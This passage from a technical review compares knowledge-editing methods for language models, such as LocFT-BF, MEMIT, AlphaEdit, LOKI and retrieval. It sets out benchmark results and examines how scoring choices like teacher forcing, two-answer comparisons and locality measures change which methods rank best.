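| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaLoRA | 3.4 | 90.6 | 2.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 51.2 |

AdaLoRA can look useless or good as an editor, depending on the schedule. FT-L stays at zero even with the better schedule because its loss is faulty. RoseLoRA, a fourth method, never exceeded 5% efficacy on any model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how few weights it allows to change.

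They also tested directly whether later edits overwrite earlier ones. They divided the 1,000 edits into five groups of 200 and trained Llama 3 8B on them with FT-M. After depth-first training, the model had lost more of the older edits, with efficacy of 0.51 for the first group, 0.71 for the second, 0.76 for the third, 0.86 for the fourth and 0.96 for the last. After five breadth-first epochs, efficacy was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every group.

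The new schedule helped capability much less. Before editing, the three models scored 57.3, 44.8 and 58.5, so breadth-first FT-M still seriously damaged all of them, and it damaged Mistral-7B slightly more than the old schedule did. As the mini-batch size grew, FT-M's capability rose until it passed AdaLoRA's, though generalization got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the noisiness of gradients from single examples. A gradient computed on one fact also pushes the model towards that fact's answer in general, and averaging over many facts partly cancels these pushes. But larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, so the weights may simply have moved less.

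The paper's own method, LocFT-BF, combines the breadth-first schedule and mini-batches with training in a single location, chosen for each model after a search. It trains the down-projection matrix of layer 22 in Llama 3 8B, the down-projection matrix of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B.

### Three thousand edits, and a hundred thousand

Yang and colleagues then compared LocFT-BF with six specialized editors on 3,000 edits. The zsRE results for five of the six appear here. The sixth, RECT, stayed below 10% efficacy on every model.

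| | Llama 3 8B: efficacy (%) | Llama 3 8B: generalization (%) | Llama 3 8B: capability | Mistral-7B: efficacy (%) | Mistral-7B: capability | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: capability | Seconds per edit, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 39.6 | 47.9 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 16.3 | 12.31 |
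| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 | – | 15.9 | – | 7.7 | – | 14.42 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 59.3 | 0.22 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 42.7 | 98.9 | 59.1 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in every combination of the study's three models and three datasets, with an average lead of 33.7 points over the next best editor. Its lead was smallest on CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, where it scored 99.7 and AlphaEdit scored 94.3. It had the highest generalization score in six of the nine combinations. It roughly tied with RLEdit and UltraEdit on capability where those two worked well. It was also far faster than the locate-then-edit methods, taking about 13.5 minutes for 3,000 edits, compared with more than eight hours for MEMIT.

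After 100,000 zsRE edits, LocFT-BF still had nearly perfect efficacy on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and preserved the models' capability, although generalization declined. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, capability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. Yang and colleagues also edited Qwen2.5-72B, which is roughly ten times the size of the models most editing studies use. After 100,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.8% and its generalization was 57.6%, while its capability had fallen from 64.8 to 62.5.

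Liu and colleagues believe LocFT-BF is the first method to sustain 100,000 edits without damaging general capabilities. That may not be right, because the title of *NeuralDB*, a 2025 paper they cite, already mentions scaling to 100,000 facts.

Generalization also fell as the models got larger. With 1,000 edits in the same layer, it was 83.4% on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and 65.3% on the 72-billion-weight one. The larger model learned the edit prompts just as well but applied the new facts to fewer rewordings.

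### What does replay cost?

LocFT-BF makes several passes over the whole set of edits, so in practice it does batch editing, although Yang and colleagues call the setting lifelong editing. When edits arrive over time, LocFT-BF requires replay, which means storing every earlier edit and training on all of them again with each new one. MEMIT doesn't need replay, and AlphaEdit needs only the keys of earlier edits.

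Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive one at a time. When they do, the maintainer can add each new edit to the stored collection and train again, or wait for a small batch to accumulate. They consider both options practical because fine-tuning is fast and even a large collection of edits is tiny compared with a model's original training text.

Their figure of 0.27 seconds per edit is the length of a run divided by the number of edits in it. If one more edit arrives after the first 3,000, retraining on the whole collection takes about 13.5 minutes. Building up the 3,000 edits one at a time would take about 14 days, compared with eight hours for MEMIT. If the maintainer waits for groups of 100, it would take about 3.5 hours, or roughly four seconds per edit, which is less than half of MEMIT's time. At 100,000 edits, each full run would take about 7.5 hours. These rough estimates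 assume that every run needs the same number of passes, though a run that starts from the already edited weights might need fewer. Replay therefore suits weekly updates better than corrections that have to take effect at once.

Replay also makes it harder to say what the comparison measures. LocFT-BF optimized all the edits jointly, while the rivals worked through them in sequence, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that joint optimization alone is worth a great deal. A specialized editor can also get this benefit without storing old edits. Liu and colleagues derived an update for MEMIT that handles one edit at a time and arrives at the same matrix as a single batch. If Δ is the total change to W so far, k the new edit's key, and r the gap between the required output and the original model's output, then

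A ← A + λ₁kkᵀ

Δ ← Δ + λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here A starts as the weighted key statistics from ordinary text, and λ₁ sets the weight of the edits. The term Δk is the change earlier edits have already made to the output for this key. Subtracting it prevents the new edit from counting that change twice. A stays the same size however many edits are added to it, so the editor doesn't need to store the edits themselves. Statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call recursive least squares.

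With this update, MEMIT made 10,000 single zsRE edits to Qwen3-8B. Efficacy fell only from 94.8% after the first 1,000 edits to 90.9% after all 10,000, when generalization was still 84.5%. On CounterFact, efficacy ended at 91.3%, and the MMLU score fell by only two points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Locality on CounterFact ended very low, at 8.8, but it was already 11.3 after 1,000 edits.

The equivalence with a batch is exact only when MEMIT edits a single layer or treats each layer independently, and the editor has to keep a copy of the original weights to compute keys and gaps. Liu and colleagues don't include fine-tuning in their main comparison, so we can't tell from it whether LocFT-BF would beat this version of MEMIT. Their comparison does suggest that much of MEMIT's weakness in Yang and colleagues' comparison comes from applying edits sequentially.

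### Were the other editors set up fairly?

Yang and colleagues tuned the batch size for each competing method but otherwise kept the official settings. AlphaEdit's results suggest that it needed more tuning. It scored 64.5% on Llama 3 8B, but only 3.3% on Mistral-7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, where it also ruined the models' general abilities. AlphaEdit uses a threshold to decide which directions a model's keys leave unused, and the right threshold may differ between models.

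Yang and colleagues treat this instability as a weakness of the method and count fine-tuning's easy adaptation to new models as a strength. That is reasonable for someone who wants an editor that works without adjustment, but they adjusted their own method to each model, after training 160 different places in Llama 3 8B alone. In a later test on Qwen2.5-14B, they moved the RLEdit and UltraEdit edits from the layer number used in the 7B model to the layer at the same relative depth. RLEdit's efficacy rose from 8.9% to 30.5% and UltraEdit's from 12.5% to 34.2%. Both stayed far behind LocFT-BF, but the gains show how much a rival method can lose when nobody searches for its best layer.

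The search also overlapped with the final test. It used 1,000 zsRE edits and three of the five capability tests in the main comparison (GSM8K, MMLU and a translation test). This could have raised LocFT-BF's scores a little, but it can't explain a lead of 30 points in efficacy, because the model learned the edits almost perfectly at nearly every location tested. LocFT-BF also did well on data not used in the search. On 930 medical facts it scored about 98% on all three models, while the best rival scored between 45% and 71%. On a model with a different architecture, it used a default location without any search, reached 96.3% efficacy and lost only 1.5 points of capability.

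The choice of measures is a more serious limitation. Yang and colleagues report capability instead of locality, arguing that it tests more directly and rigorously whether an edit has disturbed other knowledge. Their five tests cover exam questions, search queries, sentiment, translation and arithmetic. A model could do well on all of them and still place every organization in Ankara in Glasgow. There is some reason to worry about this, because LocFT-BF's training data includes no facts that the model should preserve. When Gangadhar and Stratos's recipe left out such facts, GPT-J lost more than half of its locality on CounterFact. LocFT-BF may do better because it changes only a small part of the model, but its capability scores don't show whether it does.

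On CounterFact, LocFT-BF also generalized worse than MEMIT on two of the three models until Yang and colleagues added random text before its training prompts, as MEMIT does. The gap was widest on Qwen2.5-7B, where LocFT-BF's generalization was 11.8% and MEMIT's was 40.9%. The added text raised LocFT-BF's to 44.9%.

Changing the software also made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a standard fine-tuning package, without the added text, CounterFact generalization rose from 33.2% to 71.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 11.8% to 41.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Each edit took about 0.04 seconds. They suggest that low-level differences caused the gains, such as LlamaFactory averaging the loss over tokens while their own code averages it over examples. Two versions of the same fine-tuning method thus differed by more than fine-tuning and MEMIT did in the main comparison, so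 small gaps between editors are weak evidence that one method is better.

They also used LlamaFactory to train all of a model's weights on the 3,000 edits. On zsRE, this raised Llama 3 8B's generalization to 87.6% but cut its capability from 57.3 to 40.4. Mistral-7B's capability fell from 44.8 to 16.1. They conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for editing. Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, at least on zsRE, where its capability went from 58.5 to 59.1.

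### Sequential editing without replay

When a fact has to change immediately, methods should be tested by making one edit at a time without returning to old ones. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with up to 1,000 edits. It includes plain fine-tuning (FT) and AdaLoRA "as a lower bound on performance", and the main text mentions no search for better settings for either. These are its zsRE results for Llama 3 8B. The edit scores are calculated from the three measures because the paper uses a plain average.

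| | Efficacy after 100 edits (%) | Locality after 100 edits | Efficacy after 1,000 edits (%) | Generalization after 1,000 edits (%) | Locality after 1,000 edits | Edit score after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 84 | 42 | 83 | 80 | 11 | 26 |
| AdaLoRA | 54 | 44 | 36 | 35 | 26 | 32 |
| MEMIT | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 61 | 100 | 54 | 53 | 99 | 63 |
| AlphaEdit | 90 | 94 | 76 | 88 | 65 | 75 |
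| LOKI | 93 | 96 | 91 | 87 | 88 | 89 |

Plain fine-tuning without replay kept more of its edits than AlphaEdit did, but it damaged almost all the surrounding unedited facts. The same happened on Mistral-7B, where its locality was 7 after 1,000 edits. Forgetting earlier edits was therefore a smaller problem for this baseline than damage to unedited facts.

The ranking changed on a second task, in which the methods replaced false statements with longer correct passages. After 600 edits to Llama 3 8B, FT, the supposed lower bound, easily beat AlphaEdit, a leading specialized editor, on both perplexity and locality. FT had a perplexity of 2.02 on the new passages (1 would be perfect), against about 9,000 for AlphaEdit, and a locality of 45 against 5. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit again had worse perplexity, at 64 against 7, but much better locality.

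LOKI, which did best in the zsRE comparison, is itself a form of constrained fine-tuning. It lowers −log p(new answer) by gradient descent on the model's down-projection matrices. Its most important constraint uses the null space of each matrix W, which is the set of input directions that W maps to zero. Such directions always exist because W's input vectors are longer than its output vectors. LOKI projects each gradient so that the change to W acts only on those directions. Unlike AlphaEdit, it computes them from W and needs no text samples. It also chooses which layers to train separately for each edit, limits the size of the change, and adds a penalty intended to reduce interference.

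When Eskandar and colleagues removed the projection, the choice of layers and the penalty, efficacy after 1,000 edits was 66%, generalization 62% and locality 20%, for an edit score of 37. Restoring only the projection raised locality to 85% and the edit score to 74, about the same as AlphaEdit's. Restoring the choice of layers as well raised it to 88. Fine-tuning with a suitable constraint can therefore match or beat AlphaEdit on this benchmark without replay.

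The theory behind the projection is weaker than the results. Eskandar and colleagues prove that directions the training text never used lie in the null space of W. A guarantee that old outputs stay unchanged would require the converse, that every direction in this null space is unused. An ordinary key may well have a part that W currently ignores, and a change to W can make that part affect the output. Eskandar and colleagues also show that the null space of W is closer to AlphaEdit's than a random space of the same size is, so the protection seems real but partial.

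LOKI took 17.6 seconds per edit in the passage task, compared with 20.2 for AlphaEdit and 19.9 for WISE. AlphaEdit also needed about 56 hours on one GPU to compute its key statistics for Llama 3 8B. This adds more than five minutes per edit over 600 edits, but only two seconds per edit over 100,000.

### Half a million real updates

Most of these tests use made-up facts or a few thousand questions. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger and more realistic one, WikiBigEdit, built by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata and turning new or changed facts into questions. It has 506,035 question–answer pairs from February to July 2024, split into eight time steps of about 27,000 to 122,000 questions each. Additional questions reword the originals or test related facts that didn't change.

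Thede and colleagues compared the editors ROME, MEMIT and WISE with two forms of fine-tuning and with retrieval. ROME and MEMIT, which received one edit at a time, collapsed within the first few hundred updates to Llama-2-7B. WISE roughly matched the best method for fewer than 500 updates, then declined, and by 10,000 its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model.

Both forms of fine-tuning use LoRA with a rank of 4. In the first, the program trains for ten epochs on each time step and continues with the same LoRA matrices on the next, without replay of earlier steps. The second adds model merging. After each time step, it combines the weights from before and after training:

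merged weights = 0.75 × weights before + 0.25 × weights after

This keeps a quarter of the change that the model has just learned, and training on the next step starts from the merged weights.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate program stores every question and answer, along with a vector that represents the question. When a user asks something, the program finds the two stored questions whose vectors are most similar to that of the user's question and places them, with their answers, in front of it. The model then only has to read the new fact from its prompt.

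The following averages over five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, are calculated from the results for the individual models:

| | New facts (%) | Range across models (%) | Reworded questions (%) | Related facts that didn't change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.4 | 41–50 | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 29–63 | 47.2 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 60–67 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 95–99 | 84.3 | 54.1 |

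(The unedited models score surprisingly well for questions about recent changes. Thede and colleagues also report that 82% of the questions were unsolved beforehand, so the two figures presumably use different criteria for a correct answer.)

LoRA alone worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then got worse. On Mistral-7B, it ended up performing worse than the unedited model, and raising the rank to 64 made training even less stable. Merging learned more slowly but kept its gains, and it overtook plain LoRA after roughly 100,000 updates. When merging kept half of each change instead of a quarter, the model learned more at first but later forgot more.

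As in Yang and colleagues' study, the comparison with the editors was unbalanced, because LoRA trained on tens of thousands of facts together while MEMIT received them one at a time. Thede and colleagues checked whether this mattered by giving MEMIT larger batches. Batches of 1,000 or 5,000 worked at first and then caused a collapse. With all 10,000 updates in one batch, MEMIT stayed stable, but its accuracy on the new facts was lower than the unedited model's. MEMIT had good batch results on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, but those came from CounterFact, and it isn't clear whether the data, the model or the settings explain the difference. Thede and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit. On 3,000 WikiBigEdit questions, Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 65% to 73% for those three editors on Llama 3 8B, and 99% for LocFT-BF.

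Retrieval scored 97% on test questions that were in the store word for word, so its 84% on reworded questions is better evidence. That is still 26 points higher than the best fine-tuning result. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts declined as the store filled up, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

Retrieval slows the model's answers. By the end of WikiBigEdit, it had roughly doubled the time for a forward pass, the computation that produces the model's output, whereas LoRA added almost nothing. Retrieving 100 entries instead of one tripled the time. Retrieval also requires a permanent store of all the edits, but LocFT-BF needs the same store if its user wants to add facts later. Fine-tuning requires computation at every update, while retrieval requires it at every question, so fine-tuning makes more sense for a model that answers many questions between updates.

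## Do the rankings survive stricter tests?

An edit can pass the tests behind these rankings even if no user would accept it. The tests often show the model part of the right answer or compare only two candidate answers, and they rarely include questions about the edited subject for which the new object is the wrong answer. Many locality tests use questions whose answers an edit is unlikely to change. Lenient tests raise every method's scores, but they change the ranking only if they raise some methods' scores more than others.

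### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many papers measure efficacy with teacher forcing, which scores each token of an answer while showing the model the correct tokens before it. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each name is one token. The edited model's top choice for the first token is "Marie", which is wrong. The test program then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model predicts "Conrad". Given "Wilhelm Conrad", it predicts "Röntgen". The edit scores two thirds, but without the supplied tokens the model would write "Marie Curie" and score nothing.

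If a model gets every token right under teacher forcing, it would also produce that answer on its own, provided it always writes its most probable token. The inflation in scores therefore comes from giving credit to partly wrong answers and from stopping the model at the length of the correct answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, one of them made up of real Google searches. GPT-4 marked each question's subject and reworded the question. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly, so the edits correct real mistakes.

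Single edits were scored in two ways. The usual method gives the model only the question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, and counts matching tokens. The stricter method puts an instruction before the question and lets the model write until it stops. GPT-4o-mini then judges the whole answer.

Average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 96% to 39% under the stricter scoring. It also fell from 96% to 44% on zsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact, so the scoring accounts for far more of the drop than the new questions do. The following averages, calculated from the individual results, cover three models and three datasets (MEND has no results for Llama 3 8B):

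| | Efficacy, usual scoring (%) | Efficacy, stricter scoring (%) | Generalization, usual scoring (%) | Generalization, stricter scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 66.2 | 77.8 | 49.2 |
| ROME | 94.0 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 94.5 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 57.6 |
| MEND | 93.4 | 46.6 | 74.8 | 34.6 |
| WISE | 93.0 | 16.5 | 76.7 | 7.9 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 2.0 | 25.9 | 4.2 |

FT-M, the fine-tuning baseline with the corrected loss, had the best or joint-best efficacy in all nine combinations of model and dataset under the usual scoring. Under the stricter scoring, it led in only three and went from six points ahead of ROME to seven points behind. For single edits, the usual scoring slightly favoured fine-tuning over ROME and MEMIT, but it inflated the results of WISE and GRACE much more. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate table, which it uses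 when the model's internal vectors resemble a stored entry.

### Where the points go

To find out which part of the scoring mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes above it:

| Efficacy (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
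| + instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| + free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| + a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| + the model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Free generation lowered FT-M's score by 14 points and ROME's by 8. For every method except GRACE, the largest drop came from letting the model end its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as incorrect, so part of the drop comes from models that learned the fact but didn't stop after stating it.

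Without the instruction before the question, FT-M fell from 100% to 20% when the model had to stop by itself, and ROME fell from 95% to 48%. FT-M's loss covers only the tokens of the answer, so its training doesn't teach the model to stop after them. Adding an end marker to the training answer might fix much of this, but the comparison didn't test that. It uses FT-M as EasyEdit provides it, without the random text before the prompt that improved generalization in other studies.

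FT-M scored far higher than the other methods after 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits. Under the stricter scoring, its efficacy averaged 40.5% across the three models, compared with 10.9% for WISE and almost zero for ROME, MEMIT and MEND. (The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average for the methods other than FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3%.) But FT-M also seriously damaged the models, with locality averaging 9% under the same scoring.

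FT-M also got worse with larger batches, while MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch. The later results for LocFT-BF seem to conflict with this, possibly because FT-M trained on one batch before moving on to the next in this experiment, while Yang and colleagues made several passes over all the edits in the LocFT-BF paper. They report robust performance on QAEdit too. Their efficacy figures for 1,000 edits are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests they counted each answer as wholly right or wrong. If so, partial credit doesn't explain LocFT-BF's high scores.

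### Comparing two answers

CounterFact compares only the old and new objects, so a third answer can beat both without affecting the score. Here are some made-up probabilities for an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, where no token in the last row exceeds 0.10:

| Next token | Darrieux, after the edit | Montesquieu, before the edit | Montesquieu, after the edit |
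|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| German | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| All others together | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The edit passes the efficacy test because English is more probable than French for Darrieux, and the locality test because French is still more probable than English for Montesquieu. But the model would output "German" for both, so it has failed to learn the new fact about Darrieux and has lost the old one about Montesquieu.

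Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, scored the same edits both by comparing probabilities and by requiring an exact match with the new object. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods, in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, efficacy was only 1 to 4 points lower under exact match on CounterFact, but 17 to 27 points lower on WikiCounterfact, a related dataset. The drop was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit's efficacy on WikiCounterfact fell from 86.7% to 42.0%. A near-perfect score on the probability comparison can therefore correspond to very different exact-match scores on different datasets.

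There is little sign that this leniency favours either side for single CounterFact edits. Under the stricter scoring in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-M averaged 84% efficacy on CounterFact, and ROME and MEMIT averaged about 86%. The effect on large batches is less clear. Gangadhar and Stratos found that fine-tuning and MEMIT nearly tied after 10,000 edits, but their scoring compared two probabilities, and requiring an exact match might lower the two methods' scores by different amounts.

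Some newer papers use stricter scoring. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* counts an edit as successful only if the new object is the most probable answer, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results with both teacher forcing and free generation. *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match and finds that ROME, MEMIT and MEND lose almost all their efficacy on CounterFact after long sequences of edits to two Llama models. But *ALOE* compares its editor with five specialized editors and doesn't test fine-tuning.

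### Negated questions

A model that said "English" whenever Danielle Darrieux was mentioned would score perfectly on efficacy and generalization. To test for this, Liu and colleagues edited models with either "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then prompted each model with both "is" and "is not". If only one of the edit and the prompt contains "not", the model shouldn't answer "English".

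These are the percentages of prompts for which Llama 3 8B still gave the target after MEMIT edits. MQuAKE is another editing dataset.

| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| is | is not | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| is not | is not | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| is not | is | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

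The other eight methods gave similar results on Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets and that editing relies on shortcuts between a subject and an object, much as adversarial attacks exploit meaningless patterns. But in their results for WikiCounterfact, only 4% to 8% of negated prompts produced the target after an ordinary edit, an exception they don't explain.

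This failure is unsurprising given how locate-then-edit methods work. A model like Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. These methods write the new fact at that position, before the negation. Processing in later layers and at later tokens would have to account for the "not", but the edit doesn't train the model to do this.

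The tests didn't include fine-tuning. Fine-tuning updates weights using the whole prompt, so in principle it could teach a model to treat "is" and "is not" differently, but a single positive sentence provides no training signal for that distinction. Researchers could add negated prompts to the training data, much as Gangadhar and Stratos added facts that the edit should leave unchanged. It is an open question whether this would work, or whether ordinary fine-tuning would fail as badly as MEMIT.

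The tests also lack a baseline for unedited facts. An unedited model might well complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models misjudge negated text even without editing, and that editing negated facts with AlphaEdit helped only slightly. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from a general weakness with negation.

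The ranking changed when Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new fact was true or false. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had the lowest efficacy of the nine methods under exact match (95.6%) but the highest accuracy on the true-or-false questions (76.5%). MEMIT fell from 98.2% to 64.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit on these questions, though neither reached 40%.

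### Locality depends on which questions you ask

Locality tests with unrelated questions favour fine-tuning because they miss most of its damage. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, single FT-M edits to Llama 3 8B had a locality of 95.3% on zsRE, where the questions are unrelated to the edit, but only 24.3% on CounterFact, where they concern neighbouring facts. ROME scored 99.4% and 93.1%. The gap was smaller on the other two models, but FT-M still did much worse than ROME on neighbouring facts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) found the same pattern on GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning's locality was 97.9% on zsRE and 77.6% on CounterFact, compared with 99.1% and 95.9% for ROME.

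Tests on neighbouring facts can instead favour specialized editors if the prompts don't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) describe a ROME edit that changes the Louvre's location to Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model answered "Rome". To test for such effects, they created CounterFact+ by putting a sentence stating the edit before each of CounterFact's neighbour prompts.

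| Locality (%) | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, probably because they tend to repeat an answer they have just read. But scores fall much more for ROME and MEMIT than for FT-L, the fine-tuning baseline that limits how much each weight can change, and FT-L moves from last or joint last place to first. This doesn't make FT-L the better editor overall, because it often fails to apply the new fact to reworded prompts. An edit that has a weak effect in new contexts also tends to affect other facts less.

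### Measuring change without a correct answer

Another problem with the usual locality scores is that they compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's answers, rather than with the model's own answers before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in detail. With GPT-5-nano as the judge, unedited Llama 3 8B's answers agreed with the dataset on only 33% of sampled locality questions from zsRE and 51% of those from CounterFact.

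Teacher forcing largely hides this mismatch. The model scored 40.6% on the zsRE questions where its answer agreed with the dataset, and 37.6% where it didn't. Once the test program has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person. Requiring the exact wording is too strict because it rejects "MIT", while the Montesquieu example shows that comparing two candidates is too lenient.

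Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. They take the *k* most probable next tokens after a prompt, before and after editing, and measure the overlap:

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both sets) / k

With k = 1, this is the share of prompts whose top choice stays the same. In the Montesquieu example it is 0, because the top choice changes from French to German. They also use the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is about 1.1 in that example if we treat all other tokens as a single token.

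A test of whether these measures respond to damage used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch, with different values of λ, the weight that protects old outputs. Reducing λ from 1.5 million to 150 lowered the usual locality score only from 89.7 to 87.1, but lowered the top-1 overlap from 95.4% to 74.1%. At MEMIT's standard setting of 15,000, the usual score was 87.7, within two points of the unedited model's 89.3, but the edited model's top choice differed on 23% of the prompts.

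The new measure also changes how the editors rank. These are the results for six of the ten editors they tested on Llama 3 8B:

| | CounterFact efficacy (%) | CounterFact usual locality | CounterFact top-1 overlap (%) | zsRE usual locality | zsRE top-1 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
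| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |

On zsRE, AdaEdit and PMET have the best locality of all ten editors by the usual measure, but only RLEdit has a lower top-1 overlap. WISE has the highest overlap on both datasets, largely because it changed so little; its efficacy on CounterFact was 18%.

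Liu and colleagues also checked whether the editors ranked similarly on the two datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 for the usual locality scores and 0.82 for the new measures. Rankings by the usual scores on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to which editor will preserve old knowledge on another.

The proposed measure uses only one token, so it can't distinguish a new answer from a new way of starting the same answer. This may explain part of the low overlap on zsRE, where the edits teach the model to answer with a bare name. The strong response to λ is not very surprising, because λ penalizes changes inside the model and the new measures record changes in its output.

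This comparison also omits ordinary fine-tuning. But top-k overlap would penalize the changed answers that gave Gangadhar and Stratos's recipe most of its lead on zsRE. On this point, the usual measure favours fine-tuning on data that resemble the test.

### Why capability can't stand in for neighbouring facts

Tests of general capability are too broad to detect this kind of local damage. Suppose a model knows ten million facts, and each of 3,000 edits corrupts ten neighbouring ones. That makes 30,000 wrong facts, or 0.3% of the total. A general test of 1,000 factual questions would include about three of them. At 70% accuracy, the random choice of questions typically shifts the score by about 14 correct answers, which would hide the damage. But a person who asked about the neighbours of an edited fact would quickly get wrong answers.

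This gap matters for LocFT-BF because Yang and colleagues prioritized capability when choosing which weights to train. They might have chosen different layers if their search had included neighbouring facts.

The table below summarizes the stricter tests by type of method. "Simple fine-tuning" is FT-L in the CounterFact+ row and FT-M elsewhere. "Tuned fine-tuning" means fine-tuning with better data or carefully chosen settings, such as Gangadhar and Stratos's recipe or LocFT-BF. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the comparison didn't include that type of method.

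| Test | Simple fine-tuning | Tuned fine-tuning | Locate-then-edit | Meta-learned | WISE and GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy with free generation, single edits | 66 | – | 73 | 47 | 2–17 |
| Efficacy with free generation, 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits | 40 | – | 0 | 0 | 2–11 |
| Efficacy with exact match, CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | – | – | 96–98 | – | – |
| Target given despite "not", CounterFact, Llama 3 8B (lower is better) | – | – | 67–77 | – | – |
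| Locality with free generation, single CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B | 14 | – | 83–85 | – | 93–100 |
| Locality on CounterFact+, GPT-J | 54 | – | 33–40 | – | – |
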